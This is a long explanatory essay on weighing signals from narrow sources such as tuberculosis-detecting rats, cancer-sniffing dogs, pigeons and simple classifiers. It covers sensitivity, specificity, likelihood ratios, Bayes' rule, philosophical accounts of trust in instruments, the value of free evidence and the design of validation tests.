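# How capable systems should weigh signals from specialized but less intelligent sources

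## What a narrow source is and what it means to weigh one

A narrow source is a sensor, a trained animal or a simple classifier (a small program that sorts cases into classes) that responds to one kind of thing and does not understand what its response means. The receiver is the person or system that gets the signal and must decide what to believe or do about it. The receiver, such as a doctor or a large AI model, is usually far more capable than the source, yet has to take guidance from something that could not explain what it has found. Deciding how much weight to give such a signal is an old problem in medicine and engineering, and a newer one for AI systems that use tools.

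Tuberculosis screening in Tanzania illustrates the problem. APOPO, a Belgian non-profit, trains African giant pouched rats to smell the disease in sputum. Local clinics first test their patients with either a microscope (a "smear") or Xpert, a rapid molecular test. Samples from patients who test negative then go to APOPO's laboratory, where technicians heat them to make them safe and place them under a row of ten holes in the floor of a long chamber. About five rats take turns along the row. Each has been trained to hold its nose in a hole for at least three seconds when it smells tuberculosis. That pause is an alert, a positive signal from a narrow source. Technicians then concentrate the sample, examine it under a microscope, and report only confirmed positives to the clinic.

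In 2023 the clinics found 4,541 cases on their own. *The incremental value of tuberculosis detecting African giant pouched rats* (Agizew, Soka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rats led the laboratory to 2,176 more, an increase of 48%. APOPO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a running total of 35,797 extra cases from just over a million samples. The rats are attractive partly because they are fast. They get through 100 samples in under 20 minutes, while a clinic technician may need up to four days.

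Part of the 48% comes from the second test itself, though, because the laboratory's concentrated smear picks up fainter infections than a clinic's routine one. Technicians also re-examined only the samples that a rat had picked out, so nobody knows how many cases the rest contained. The rats provide a cheap way to choose which samples to re-examine.

### Intelligence, understanding and reliability

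Asking whether the rats are clever enough to trust mixes up intelligence, understanding and reliability, and a source often has one without the others. Intelligence is general ability, the range of problems that a person, animal or machine can solve or learn to solve. Understanding is a grasp of the particular task, here of what tuberculosis is and why it matters that a sample contains it. Reliability is how often the response matches the fact. According to *Reproducibility of African giant pouched rats detecting Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the animals respond to volatile compounds from the tuberculosis bacterium and ignore those from similar bacteria. That is all the job requires, and a rat can learn through rewards to pause at those compounds without understanding what tuberculosis is.

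Pigeons succeeded at one medical task and failed at a similar one. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, used food pellets to teach pigeons to peck one coloured button for malignant breast tissue and another for benign. After 15 days the birds were right about 85% of the time, and they did almost as well on slides they had never seen, so they had learned something about the tissue rather than just memorising pictures. The team then trained pigeons on suspicious masses in mammograms. After 80 days the birds scored 71% on familiar images but 50% on new ones, no better than chance.

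A claim that the pigeons are reliable is therefore incomplete unless it names the task. A receiver who concluded from the tissue slides that pigeons can see cancer would have gone badly wrong on the mammograms, and the birds' behaviour would have given no warning, since they went on pecking. People can be in a similar position. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* describes volunteers with no medical training who learned, from labelled examples and feedback, to detect certain cancers in mammograms. The volunteers were far more intelligent than pigeons, but they did not need a radiologist's understanding to become useful detectors.

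### Why the more intelligent party can be the worse detector

Sometimes the receiver lacks the input, and reasoning cannot make up for it. A chest physician understands tuberculosis better than any rat but cannot smell it in a cup of sputum, as a rat can. *Canine Olfaction* (Kokocińska-Kusiak, Woszczyło and colleagues, 2021) describes the anatomical reasons dogs can detect odours that humans miss. About an eighth of each sniff goes straight to the smelling region of the dog's nose, where odour molecules build up instead of leaving with the next breath. Roughly 20% of a dog's smell-receptor genes are inactive, compared with more than half of a human's. Dogs can often detect concentrations well below the limit of laboratory instruments.

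In more surprising cases, the receiver has all the same data and still does worse. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier language model, whole tables of numbers in a single prompt. Some rows carried labels, and the model had to label the others without tools. It did worse than simple statistical methods, some of them fifty years old. The researchers then re-expressed 31 datasets in varying numbers of columns. Eight classical methods held steady or improved as the number of columns grew, and only the language model got worse. From about 16 columns on, it mostly did no better than always guessing the most common class. The model could read the tables. When the researchers planted the answer in one column among as many as 60, it nearly always found the answer and copied it out. But it could not combine many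 columns into one judgement, and the reason is still unknown.

That result is for the model working unaided. If it were allowed to run code, it could fit one of the classical methods itself, which amounts to consulting a narrow source.

Practice on the exact task also matters, probably more than anything else. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of a rare kind of payment event at the card company Visa, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Frontier language models with no training on the task caught 0.00% of the events. LightGBM, a decision-tree program with about 130,000 adjustable numbers, caught 8.1% after training on the company's records, and Visa's production model caught 37.5%. The frontier models were tested on a smaller set of 10,000 transactions, so the gaps are approximate. The best single detector, at 38.3%, was a small language model that the team had trained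 on billions of labelled records. Language models can therefore do this task, but the frontier models had no long run of corrected examples like the one the rats got from their trainers.

A receiver can also misread a good signal. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín et al., 2026) tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on videos of instruments with moving indicators, and found the models' readings too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring.

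The simpler detector does not always win. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 at spotting anxiety in social-media posts, ahead of every smaller model trained for the purpose. (The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching real cases without raising false alerts.) Another frontier model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored 0.806, narrowly behind a small trained model at 0.812. Posts are text, which is the kind of data these frontier models are mainly trained on. The only safe way to choose a detector is to compare the candidates on the task itself.

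### How reliable is it?

Such comparisons need a vocabulary, and the rats can supply the illustrations. Agizew and colleagues also ran the animals on samples from patients whose Xpert result the laboratory already knew:

| | Xpert positive | Xpert negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rats gave an alert | 1,151 | 4,950 |
| Rats gave no alert | 15 | 12,467 |
| Total | 1,166 | 17,417 |

Sensitivity is the share of targets to which the source responds: 1,151 out of 1,166, or 98.7%. Specificity is the share of non-targets to which it does not respond: 12,467 out of 17,417, or 71.6%. The other 28.4% of non-targets are false alarms. Both numbers are needed to judge the source, since a rat that paused at every hole would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. The base rate is the share of targets among all the samples examined, regardless of how the rats respond: 1,166 out of 18,583, or about 6.3%.

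The likelihood ratio puts sensitivity and specificity together. It is how many times more probable a signal is when the target is present than when it is absent:

likelihood ratio of an alert = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A ratio of 1 means that the signal carries no information. An alert from the rats has a ratio of about 3.5, so it multiplies the odds of disease by about 3.5. Their silence has a ratio of about 0.018, which divides the odds by more than 50. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence than an alert, and the same source can deserve quite different weights depending on which signal it gives.

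All these figures depend on which test the rats are compared with. Reither, Jugheli and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Giant African Pouched Rats for Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, compared them with culture, the slow and thorough method of growing the bacteria, and found a sensitivity of only 56.9% and a specificity of 80.5%. Xpert also misses cases. The table counts every alert on an Xpert-negative patient as a mistake, but the main finding of Agizew and colleagues is that 1,409 such patients had tuberculosis, so some of those 4,950 "false" alarms were presumably right. Mulder, Mgode and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of giant African pouched rats for diagnosing tuberculosis*, conclude that the rats are too inaccurate to use alone but useful for finding missed cases where better tests are unavailable, which seems fair.

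Discrimination is how well a source separates targets from non-targets overall. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, explains the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kanaan, Farkas and colleagues (2021), in *Rats sniff out pulmonary tuberculosis from sputum*, pooled seven studies and found that the rats had an AUC of 0.93 for single samples and 0.82 for patients. APOPO's own scientists carried out all seven studies. Reither and colleagues found an AUC of 0.72 with culture as the reference standard.

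A source is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days to which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is the ability to tell cases apart. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. A classifier that scores every target 0.9 and every non-target 0.8 separates them perfectly, but its scores can't be used as probabilities. A rat doesn't state a probability, so the receiver has to supply one.

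### How probable is the target now?

The prior is the receiver's probability before taking a signal into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. With no other information about a case, the base rate serves as the prior. Bayes' rule connects the prior to the posterior, and it is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

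The rule gives the probability of a target after an alert as

P(target | alert) = P(alert | target) × P(target) ÷ P(alert)

where the upright bar means "given". The same formula holds for a non-target. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels the awkward term P(alert) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the simplest case, weighing a signal means doing this one multiplication. *Bayes at the Bedside*, which applies the rule to a blood marker in multiple sclerosis, recommends this form for clinical reasoning because it is more intuitive.

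A rare target can remain unlikely even after a strong alert. For example, an alarm with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 1 = 95. If the target is present in 1 case in 1,000, the prior odds are 1 to 999. An alert raises them to 95 to 999, which is a probability of 95 ÷ 1,094, or about 9%.

Among 100,000 cases there are 100 targets, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 1% of the 99,900 non-targets, which makes 999 false alarms. False alarms far outnumber correct ones because targets are so rare. The alarm is right in 99% of all cases, but an alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare.

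How reliable a source is and how probable its target is now are therefore different questions. Sensitivity and specificity are enough to answer the first, but answering the second also requires the prior. Habibzadeh complains that clinicians want the second answer, while test performance is usually reported in terms of the first. His example is a blood test for prostate cancer with 72% sensitivity and 93% specificity. A positive result means a probability of cancer of about 98% for an 80-year-old man with a prior of 80%, but just under 5% for a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%.

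The opposite mistake is to dismiss the alarm because ten alerts in eleven are false. An alert raises the probability of a target from 0.1% to 9%, and a 9% chance of a bomb is enough to act on. With a likelihood ratio of 95, an alert makes the target more likely than not once the base rate passes about 1 in 96. In the Xpert comparison, the rats' alerts raise the probability from 6% to about 19%, which is too low for treatment but ample reason for a technician to examine the sample under a microscope.

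A receiver must first decide what kind of trust suits a source that understands nothing, then how reliable the source is on the task, and then how to respond to a single signal. If there are several signals, the receiver must combine them and check whether their sources make errors on the same cases. Finally, the receiver must decide whether to overrule a source, which means acting against its signal because of other information.

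## Deciding what kind of trust a source without understanding can bear

A patient can believe a doctor's diagnosis, and a nurse can carry out a doctor's order without forming a view of the case. Both kinds of trust assume that the doctor has an opinion. Neither APOPO's tuberculosis-detecting rats nor a pressure gauge has an opinion about what it detects. Their signals may still deserve more weight than a doctor's word, but the receiver needs a different reason to trust them.

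### Reliability without reasons

One account comes from the Australian philosopher David Armstrong's theory of human knowledge. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he argued that some beliefs count as knowledge without being backed by reasons, because of a natural relation between the believer and the world. This avoids a regress in the traditional view, which defines knowledge as true belief backed by good reasons. A person must also know those reasons, which takes further reasons, and so on without end. Armstrong's model for the relation was a good thermometer, which reads 20 degrees only when the temperature is 20. He compared simple perceptual knowledge to that reading, and a lucky true belief to the reading of a broken thermometer that is stuck at 20 on a day when the temperature happens to be 20.

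A belief can be caused by the fact that makes it true and still not be knowledge. The book extracts on the web page *David M. Armstrong* (2012) include an example. Someone in a deranged, hypersensitive state comes to believe that a certain sort of sound is nearby whenever any strong stimulus arrives. One day the stimulus happens to be that sound. The fact has caused a true belief, but the person doesn't know, because almost anything else would have produced the same belief. A rat that paused at every hole would have the same defect, even if tuberculosis did set off some of its pauses. Armstrong concluded that the causal condition is redundant once reliability is required.

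Alvin Goldman proposed a causal theory of knowledge in 1967. In 1979 he went further and argued that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can describe the process. Philosophers call views of this kind reliabilism. On such a view, understanding is one of several ways to be reliable, so a source can be reliable without it.

Chicken sexers are the stock example of a source that is reliable without understanding. They sort day-old chicks by sex for hatcheries, quickly and accurately. In the philosophers' version, which exaggerates the real practice, they have no idea how they do it. A reliabilist will usually grant that they know which chicks are female. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Robert Brandom turned to the person assessing the sorter. On his account, calling a sorter reliable means endorsing an inference from how she sorts a chick to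 what sex it is. An onlooker who has seen her record can therefore reason from "she put it in the left-hand box" to "it is female", even if she has no confidence in her own choices. APOPO's technicians are in a similar position when they draw an inference from a rat's response.

Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), is the standard case against reliabilism. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that registers the temperature and gives him correct thoughts about it. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees and accepts the thought without wondering where it came from. Lehrer held that Truetemp does not know the temperature, because he has no idea that such thoughts are trustworthy, while a strict reliabilist has to say that he does know it.

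Intuition is unreliable here. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that people's verdicts on Truetemp changed depending on which other stories they had just read. A receiver can usually avoid the dispute. If Truetemp found the surgeon's notes and checked his thoughts against a thermometer for a month, both sides would agree that he knew the temperature from then on. The receiver of a narrow source's signal can likewise check it against something independent of the source.

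### Reading an instrument and being told

Philosophers disagree about whether learning from a person is like learning from an instrument. Ernest Sosa's 2006 essay "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial" treats testimony as a special case of using an instrument, because in both cases someone accepts a claim from a source that reliably delivers true ones. Richard Moran argued the opposite in his 2005 paper "Getting Told and Being Believed". In his view, a speaker who tells a friend something takes responsibility for its truth. If the friend treats the remark merely as a symptom, as a doctor treats a rash, the friend may believe the claim without believing the speaker.

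Moran seems to be right that something goes missing, though for a receiver the important losses are practical. A gauge can't lie, which is an advantage, but nobody can ask it for its reasons or whether it has allowed for the heat of the engine next to it. Honest speakers also help their listeners in ways that go unnoticed, by saying when they are guessing and often declining to answer questions outside their competence. The pigeons gave no such warning when the researchers moved from tissue slides to mammograms. A receiver using a narrow source has to work out for itself when the source is unreliable or outside its competence.

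Trusting an instrument still involves trusting people's testimony about it. Most people have never tested their own thermometers and rely on the manufacturer who printed the scale, just as a clinic relies on APOPO's word about its rats. The people at the manufacturer and at APOPO have opinions and reputations, and a receiver can believe or disbelieve them in Moran's full sense.

Even a dependable instrument also needs someone to read it correctly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a clock that always runs eight minutes fast is reliable in a legitimate sense, but its reader has to work out which time goes with which position of the hands, because the clock doesn't contain that information. Similarly, people can interpret a rat's three-second pause as a sign of tuberculosis only if they know what the trainers rewarded.

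### Deferring to an expert's probability

Probability theory has an exact version of believing an expert. As Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, recounts, Haim Gaifman in 1988 defined an expert as someone whose probability a person will adopt simply on learning it. In symbols, where H is any claim in the expert's field,

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

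If a weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday, a person who treats the app as an expert also assigns it a 30% chance, whatever they thought before. Gaifman's models contain just two parties, which *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) describes as the reasoning agent and the expert. The agent has a single probability function, while the expert's may differ between possible states of the world, so learning the expert's opinion can be informative.

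But why is the expert an expert? Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), distinguished two answers. A "database" expert has more information. An "analyst" expert is better at judging what a given body of evidence supports. It makes sense to adopt a database expert's probability outright if she has already taken account of everything the receiver knows. An analyst may lack some of that evidence, so the receiver has to supply it and then adopt her probability for H given the evidence:

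P(H | E, and the expert's probability for H given E is x) = x

Narrow sources have something in common with both. The rats are like a database expert because they can smell what's in the sample, which the technicians can't. The old statistical methods that beat Claude Opus 4.6 on tables of numbers are more like an analyst, since they had the same data as the model and combined it better.

Neither fits well, though. A rat has not considered the patient's cough, her earlier test result or how common tuberculosis is in her district, so its response can't replace the technicians' opinion as a database expert's would. A statistical classifier can weigh only the columns it was trained on, so it can't revise its estimate on learning that the patient's brother fell ill last month, as an analyst could. And a rat's pause is not a probability, so there is no x to adopt.

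Some classifiers output a probability, but it can be wrong for a receiver whose cases include targets at a different rate from the training examples. Suppose that half of a classifier's training examples were targets, and that its outputs were well calibrated on cases like those. It gives a new case a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Since the prior odds in training were even, the case's features must have a likelihood ratio of 4. If only 1 in 100 of the receiver's own cases is a target, and targets and non-targets otherwise look the same as before, the posterior odds are 4 to 99, or about 4%. A receiver who adopted the 0.8 would overestimate the probability by a factor of about twenty, even though the classifier had worked as designed.

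### Handing over the decision

A receiver might be able to obey a source without sharing its opinion. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define deferring to an expert as preferring to let the expert's probabilities settle any decision one might face. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

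Dorst and colleagues replace Gaifman's rule because it breaks down for modest experts, who are not sure that their own opinions are the expert ones. A receiver who supposes that the expert holds particular opinions is certain which opinions are the expert's. The modest expert is not, so the receiver's opinions can't match the expert's as the rule requires. Narrow sources avoid this problem because they have no views about themselves. Dorst and colleagues' case against a popular repair of the rule is more useful here. There are two possibilities, and the "expert" always gives 20% to the true one and 80% to the false one. The receiver starts at 50% for each and can win or lose one unit by betting on either. A receiver who lets the expert choose the bet loses one unit every time, while one who chooses blindly breaks even on average. The repaired rule still counts the receiver as deferring to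 this expert.

A source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, provided the receiver knows which it has. Nobody should let an always-wrong source make decisions for them, but a receiver who knows its record can bet against its number and win every time. Obeying a signal is therefore different from learning from it, and only learning lets the receiver correct for the source's faults.

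Smaller faults show the same difference. *Local Trust*, a blog post on this theory, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is a little overconfident: when she announces 75%, the best estimate is 70%. Someone who must choose beforehand between letting Alice decide and deciding without her may still do best to let her, because the benefit of her good forecasts can outweigh the harm from the slightly bad ones. But someone who hears the 75% first can do better than either option by correcting it to 70%.

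People let devices that understand nothing make some decisions. A thermostat turns the heating on, and a fire alarm empties a building before anyone has considered base rates. Obeying the alarm is often wise, but it relies on someone's earlier judgment that the alarm was good enough for this building and this hazard. The trust is also limited to particular questions. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference, and give the example of people who defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. An office that evacuates whenever the fire alarm sounds has given it control of one decision, and should take that control back if the facts behind the rule change.

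### The signal as evidence

A narrow source that offers neither an opinion to adopt nor general authority to obey can still provide evidence. Decision analysts proposed treating human experts' judgments the same way. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) traces the idea to Peter Morris, who in 1974 likened consulting an expert to performing an experiment. Morris later added that an expert regards her probability as a summary of what she knows, while the decision-maker regards it as one more piece of data. The decision-maker estimates how likely she would be to announce that number if the claim were true and if it were false, then applies Bayes' rule. Those two probabilities are the decision-maker's model of the expert and express how credible she is.

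Roussos thinks this is a poor way to treat human experts, for four reasons. It requires the listener to have a probability in advance for every report any expert might make. It requires opinions about matters the listener has never considered, such as hurricanes in London. It lets an uninformed prior dilute good advice. And it uses the expert's figure of 30% only through the listener's guesses about what she would say, when the listener ought to move towards that figure.

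These complaints are reasonable when the source is a meteorologist, but they have much less force when it is a rat. A rat has two possible responses, so the technicians need only its sensitivity and specificity. They have already considered tuberculosis, since they had the rats trained to detect it. The rat gives no figure for them to move towards. Their prior is the base rate, which the rat does not know, and ignoring it would throw away information. The method therefore suits narrow sources rather well, although it is very laborious to apply to human experts.

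### Is the receiver a thermometer too?

We can treat people, including ourselves, the same way. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether he should regard his own beliefs as thermometer readings. Treating someone as a thermometer means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If two equally reliable thermometers disagree about whether a room is above 20 degrees, a bystander with no other evidence will give each possibility 50%. If White's judgement and a friend's are just two such readings, he can't favour his own merely because it is his. He would need some prior reason to think himself more likely to be right. White finds this worrying, but appeals to probability to suggest that it may be less bad than it seems.

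Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, examine a rule that White discussed without quite endorsing. Under this rule, someone who concludes that a claim is true should be as confident in it as they expected, beforehand, to be reliable about it. Reliability here means a propensity to be right, not a track record, since a good thermometer may give a run of bad readings by fluke. It must also be reliability given the particular outcome, which for the earlier alarm with a rare target is the 9% chance that an alert is right, not the 99% overall accuracy.

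The rule is hard to fault for thermometers, but Sliwa and Horowitz object that, for reasoners, it leaves out the quality of the reasoning. They imagine Anton, an anaesthetist who correctly works out from the medical evidence that his patient needs dose B. His colleague Anna misreads the same evidence and picks dose A. Both then hear that someone has drugged them and that doctors in their state choose correctly only 60% of the time. Under the rule, both are fully rational if they are now 60% confident in the dose they picked. Sliwa and Horowitz would instead have both be 60% confident in B, the dose the evidence supports. Enoch (2011), in *Not Just A Truthometer*, resists the comparison with thermometers for a different reason. A thinker can't stand wholly outside her own perspective, because she has to decide how much weight to give each reading, including her own.

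*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* identifies where the comparison fails. If an instrument reads either "yes" or "no" and is right with probability r whichever answer is true, a reading of "yes" has a likelihood ratio of r ÷ (1 − r), which is 1 when r is 0.5. So someone who learns that an instrument is no better than chance should return to whatever they believed before the reading. A person who was 80% sure that a wall was red, looked at it, and then heard that their colour vision was useless should go back to 80%, not 50%. Likewise, the silence of a smoke detector with a dead battery should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of fire.

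This works for eyes, friends and thermometers, but it is harder to apply to one's own reasoning. Consider a pilot who calculates from her dials that she has enough fuel, then hears that lack of oxygen has been impairing her reasoning. It seems sensible for her to become less confident. But an ordinary Bayesian update gives her no reason to, because before take-off she would have agreed that what the dials imply about the fuel doesn't depend on the state of her brain. The paper concludes that treating her reasoning as an instrument can't coherently justify becoming less confident if she is supposed to be uncertain about what it is rational to believe.

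A narrow source raises no such difficulty, because the receiver does all the reasoning. The receiver can treat the source purely as an instrument, like a thermometer, but it can't always treat itself that way, because something has to interpret the readings. On a specific question, however, such as whether a sample contains tuberculosis, the receiver's unaided guess has a track record like any other. The receiver's general intelligence is no reason to give that guess more weight than its record supports, but it does matter in interpreting the source's signal and sometimes in deciding to overrule it.

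### What a free signal is worth

Why consult a crude source at all? The statistician I. J. Good gave a general answer in a short paper of 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He proved that, by the receiver's own estimate, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The argument takes a few lines. A receiver who ignores the signal has to choose one action for every case. A receiver who looks can choose the best action for each possible signal, and is free to choose the same action every time. In symbols, where s is a signal and a is an action,

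sum over s of P(s) × [max over a of E(utility of a | s)] ≥ max over a of E(utility of a)

The two sides are equal when no signal would change the choice, and looking is strictly better when some signal would.

Suppose a hazard has a 30% probability. Evacuating carries a loss of 20 either way, and staying carries a loss of 100 if the hazard is real. Without a signal, the receiver should evacuate, because staying has an expected loss of 30. Now add a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. It sounds in 31% of cases, 24% with a real hazard and 7% without. An alarm raises the probability of a hazard to 24 ÷ 31, or 77%, so the receiver evacuates. Silence lowers it to 6 ÷ 69, or about 9%, so the receiver stays, with an expected loss of about 9. The overall expected loss is 0.31 × 20 for evacuations plus 0.06 × 100 for missed hazards, or 12.2, which is 7.8 less than without the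 detector. A perfect detector would reduce it to 6. The benefit here comes entirely from the silences, because the receiver would have evacuated without a detector.

Good's theorem applies only if the signal is free and takes no time to obtain, and if looking at it changes neither the hazard nor the available actions. A rival who can see the receiver looking, for example, may respond in ways that make the information harmful. The receiver must also update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak has argued that people who give extra weight to bad outcomes can reasonably turn down free evidence.

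David Blackwell showed in 1953 how to compare two sources without knowing the stakes. One detector is at least as informative as another if the second one's signals could be produced by adding random noise to the first one's. For example, a detector heard over a radio link that garbles some of its signals can't be more informative than the same detector heard directly. Blackwell proved that this relation holds exactly when every decision-maker, with any prior and any stakes, would expect to do at least as well with the first detector as with the second.

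For many pairs of detectors, neither is better in every case, and which one deserves more trust depends on what the receiver has to decide. One such pair is the detector above and a more easily triggered one with 99% sensitivity and a 40% false-alarm rate. If evacuating costs 10, the second is better, with an expected cost of 6.1 against 9.1. If evacuating costs 40, the first is better, at 18.4 against 23.4.

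Good's guarantee also holds only by the receiver's own estimate, and the receiver may be wrong about the source. Suppose that the original detector has deteriorated until its true sensitivity is 30%, but the receiver still believes 80% and goes on evacuating only when it sounds:

| | True sensitivity 80% | True sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, alarm sounds | 24% | 9% |
| Hazard, silence | 6% | 21% |
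| No hazard, alarm sounds | 7% | 7% |
| No hazard, silence | 63% | 63% |
| Expected cost | 12.2 | 24.2 |

The receiver would now do better to ignore the detector and always evacuate, for a loss of 20. The low sensitivity is harmless in itself, because a receiver who knew about it would calculate that silence still leaves a 25% chance of a hazard and would evacuate anyway, for the same loss. The extra loss of 4.2 comes from the false belief that silence means safety.

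The receiver's estimate of the detector's sensitivity doesn't have to be exact. With these costs, evacuating only on an alarm is better than ignoring the detector as long as its true sensitivity is above 47.5%. A receiver who believes the sensitivity is 80% can therefore overestimate it by more than 30 percentage points and still gain from using the detector.

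## Measuring how reliable the source is, and keeping the measurement current

To measure a source's reliability accurately, a receiver needs a validation, which is a test on cases whose true answers are known independently of the source. The receiver then has to keep testing because a source can deteriorate, as the hazard detector did.

### Designing the test

*Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings* (Mallikarjun, Swartz and colleagues, 2023) describes a small validation study with most of the right features. Chronic wasting disease is a fatal brain disease of deer. The standard tests need tissue from a dead animal, so the team trained three pet dogs to pick out the faeces of infected deer. Each dog searched a steel wheel whose eight ports held samples or distractors such as paper towels, and alerted by standing and staring at one port.

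Test cases should be new to the source and resemble the ones it will meet in use. A dog can memorise particular samples, as the pigeons seem to have done with mammograms. For the final laboratory test, the team used 5 positive and 24 negative samples that no dog had smelled before. The researchers also balanced their samples for the sex and home region of the deer. Otherwise, a dog that had only learned to tell Midwestern deer from Southern ones might have seemed to detect the disease.

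Some rounds should contain no target. If every round has exactly one, a dog can do well by choosing whichever sample smells most suspicious, and nobody finds out what it does when it should ignore them all. About half of the dogs' practice rounds on the wheel had no positive sample, and the test included such rounds too.

The people near the source shouldn't know the answers, because a handler who expects a target can cause a false alert. In this study, the handlers didn't know where the positive samples were, and the researchers who knew stayed in the next room. The researchers scored only each dog's first encounter with each sample, so that the dogs couldn't improve their scores by learning during the test.

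The last step is to count the alerts. The dogs alerted on 6 of 15 encounters with a positive sample and on 5 of 65 with a negative one. This gives a sensitivity of 40%, a false-alarm rate of about 8%, and a likelihood ratio of 5.2. Each figure needs a margin of error. With only 15 encounters, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 20% to 64%. That interval is too narrow because all three dogs smelled the same five positive samples, so one unusual deer would have counted three times.

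### What fifty clean blanks can show

A perfect score is easy to misread. Suppose that a source responds to 90% of targets and gives no false alarms in 50 blanks (test cases without a target). Dividing 90% by a false-alarm rate of zero gives an infinite likelihood ratio, so one alert would make the receiver certain. But a source whose real false-alarm rate is f will get through 50 blanks without a mistake with probability

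(1 − f)^50

This is still 5% when f is 5.8%. By the usual standard, then, 50 clean blanks can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 6%, and a cautious receiver should credit the source with a likelihood ratio of only

0.90 ÷ 0.06 = 15

If the target is present in 1 case in 1,000, an alert with that ratio raises its probability to only about 1.5%.

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the highest plausible false-alarm rate after n clean blanks at about 3 ÷ n. Supporting a likelihood ratio of 100 for the same source would require a rate below 0.9%, which would take about 333 clean blanks to establish. Testing more targets would help much less, because even a sensitivity of 100% would raise the ratio only from 15 to about 17. Anyone validating a source for a rare target should therefore spend most of the effort on blanks.

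### The breast-cancer dogs

KDOG, a project at the Institut Curie in Paris, shows how far a promising result can fall when the test changes. The project aimed to develop a cheap screening method in which a woman wears a compress on her breast overnight and a dog smells the sweat. According to Institut Curie's *KDOG's Story* (2021), two Malinois in the pilot practised for six months on lines of four samples, always with one from a woman with breast cancer and three from women without it. They then picked out 90.3% of the cancer samples in a test on unfamiliar ones. *A New Transcutaneous Method for Breast Cancer Detection with Dogs* (Thuleau, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) called this result a proof of concept. A dog choosing at random would have scored 25%, so the dogs had clearly learned something. But every line contained a cancer sample, so the pilot couldn't show how a dog would respond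 to four samples from healthy women.

The full trial was much harder. Tardivon, Mesurolle and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective trial for breast cancer diagnosis by canine odorology*, collected sweat from 181 women on the night before a biopsy. The biopsies found 107 cancers and 74 benign lesions. According to Institut Curie's *From canine odorology to electronic noses* (2025), the two dogs could now face several positive samples at once, or none. Their results, with the likelihood ratios worked out from them, were:

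| What counts as an alert | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen dog halts | 68% | 27% | 0.93 |
| At least one of the two halts | 80.4% | 21.6% | 1.03 |
| Both halt | 48.6% | 45.9% | 0.90 |

For a single dog, the ratio is 0.68 ÷ (1 − 0.27) = 0.68 ÷ 0.73, or 0.93. In the trial, 59% of the women had cancer. An alert from one dog lowers that probability to 57%, so it provides almost no information, and the small change is in the wrong direction. The difference between 0.93 and 1 is well within chance for a trial of this size. A dog that ignored the smell and stopped at random at seven samples out of ten would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, close to the 68% and 27% measured here.

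Institut Curie's announcement gives a more flattering figure, that 80% of the positive samples were identified by at least one dog, but at least one dog also halted at 78% of the benign ones. The institute concedes that the dogs are not accurate enough for clinical use but maintains that they can detect cancer in sweat. The overall figures don't support that claim, though one result hints at it. Tardivon and colleagues report that the dogs did best when a line contained both kinds of sample and struggled when all were negative. Perhaps the dogs could compare samples within a line, as in the pilot, but couldn't judge a single sample by itself, which a clinic would need them to do.

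The comparison group had also changed. Institut Curie's *KDOG Clinical Study* (2021) explains that the dogs' negative training samples came from volunteers with clear mammograms, whereas every woman in the trial had a lesion that doctors thought suspicious enough to biopsy. A cancer patient may differ from a healthy volunteer in many ways besides the cancer. She has a lump, perhaps with inflammation around it, and she may be anxious or taking medication. If any of these differences affect her smell, a dog can earn its reward by learning them. A woman with a benign lesion is likely to share most of them, which leaves the dog with only the odour of cancer itself, if there is one.

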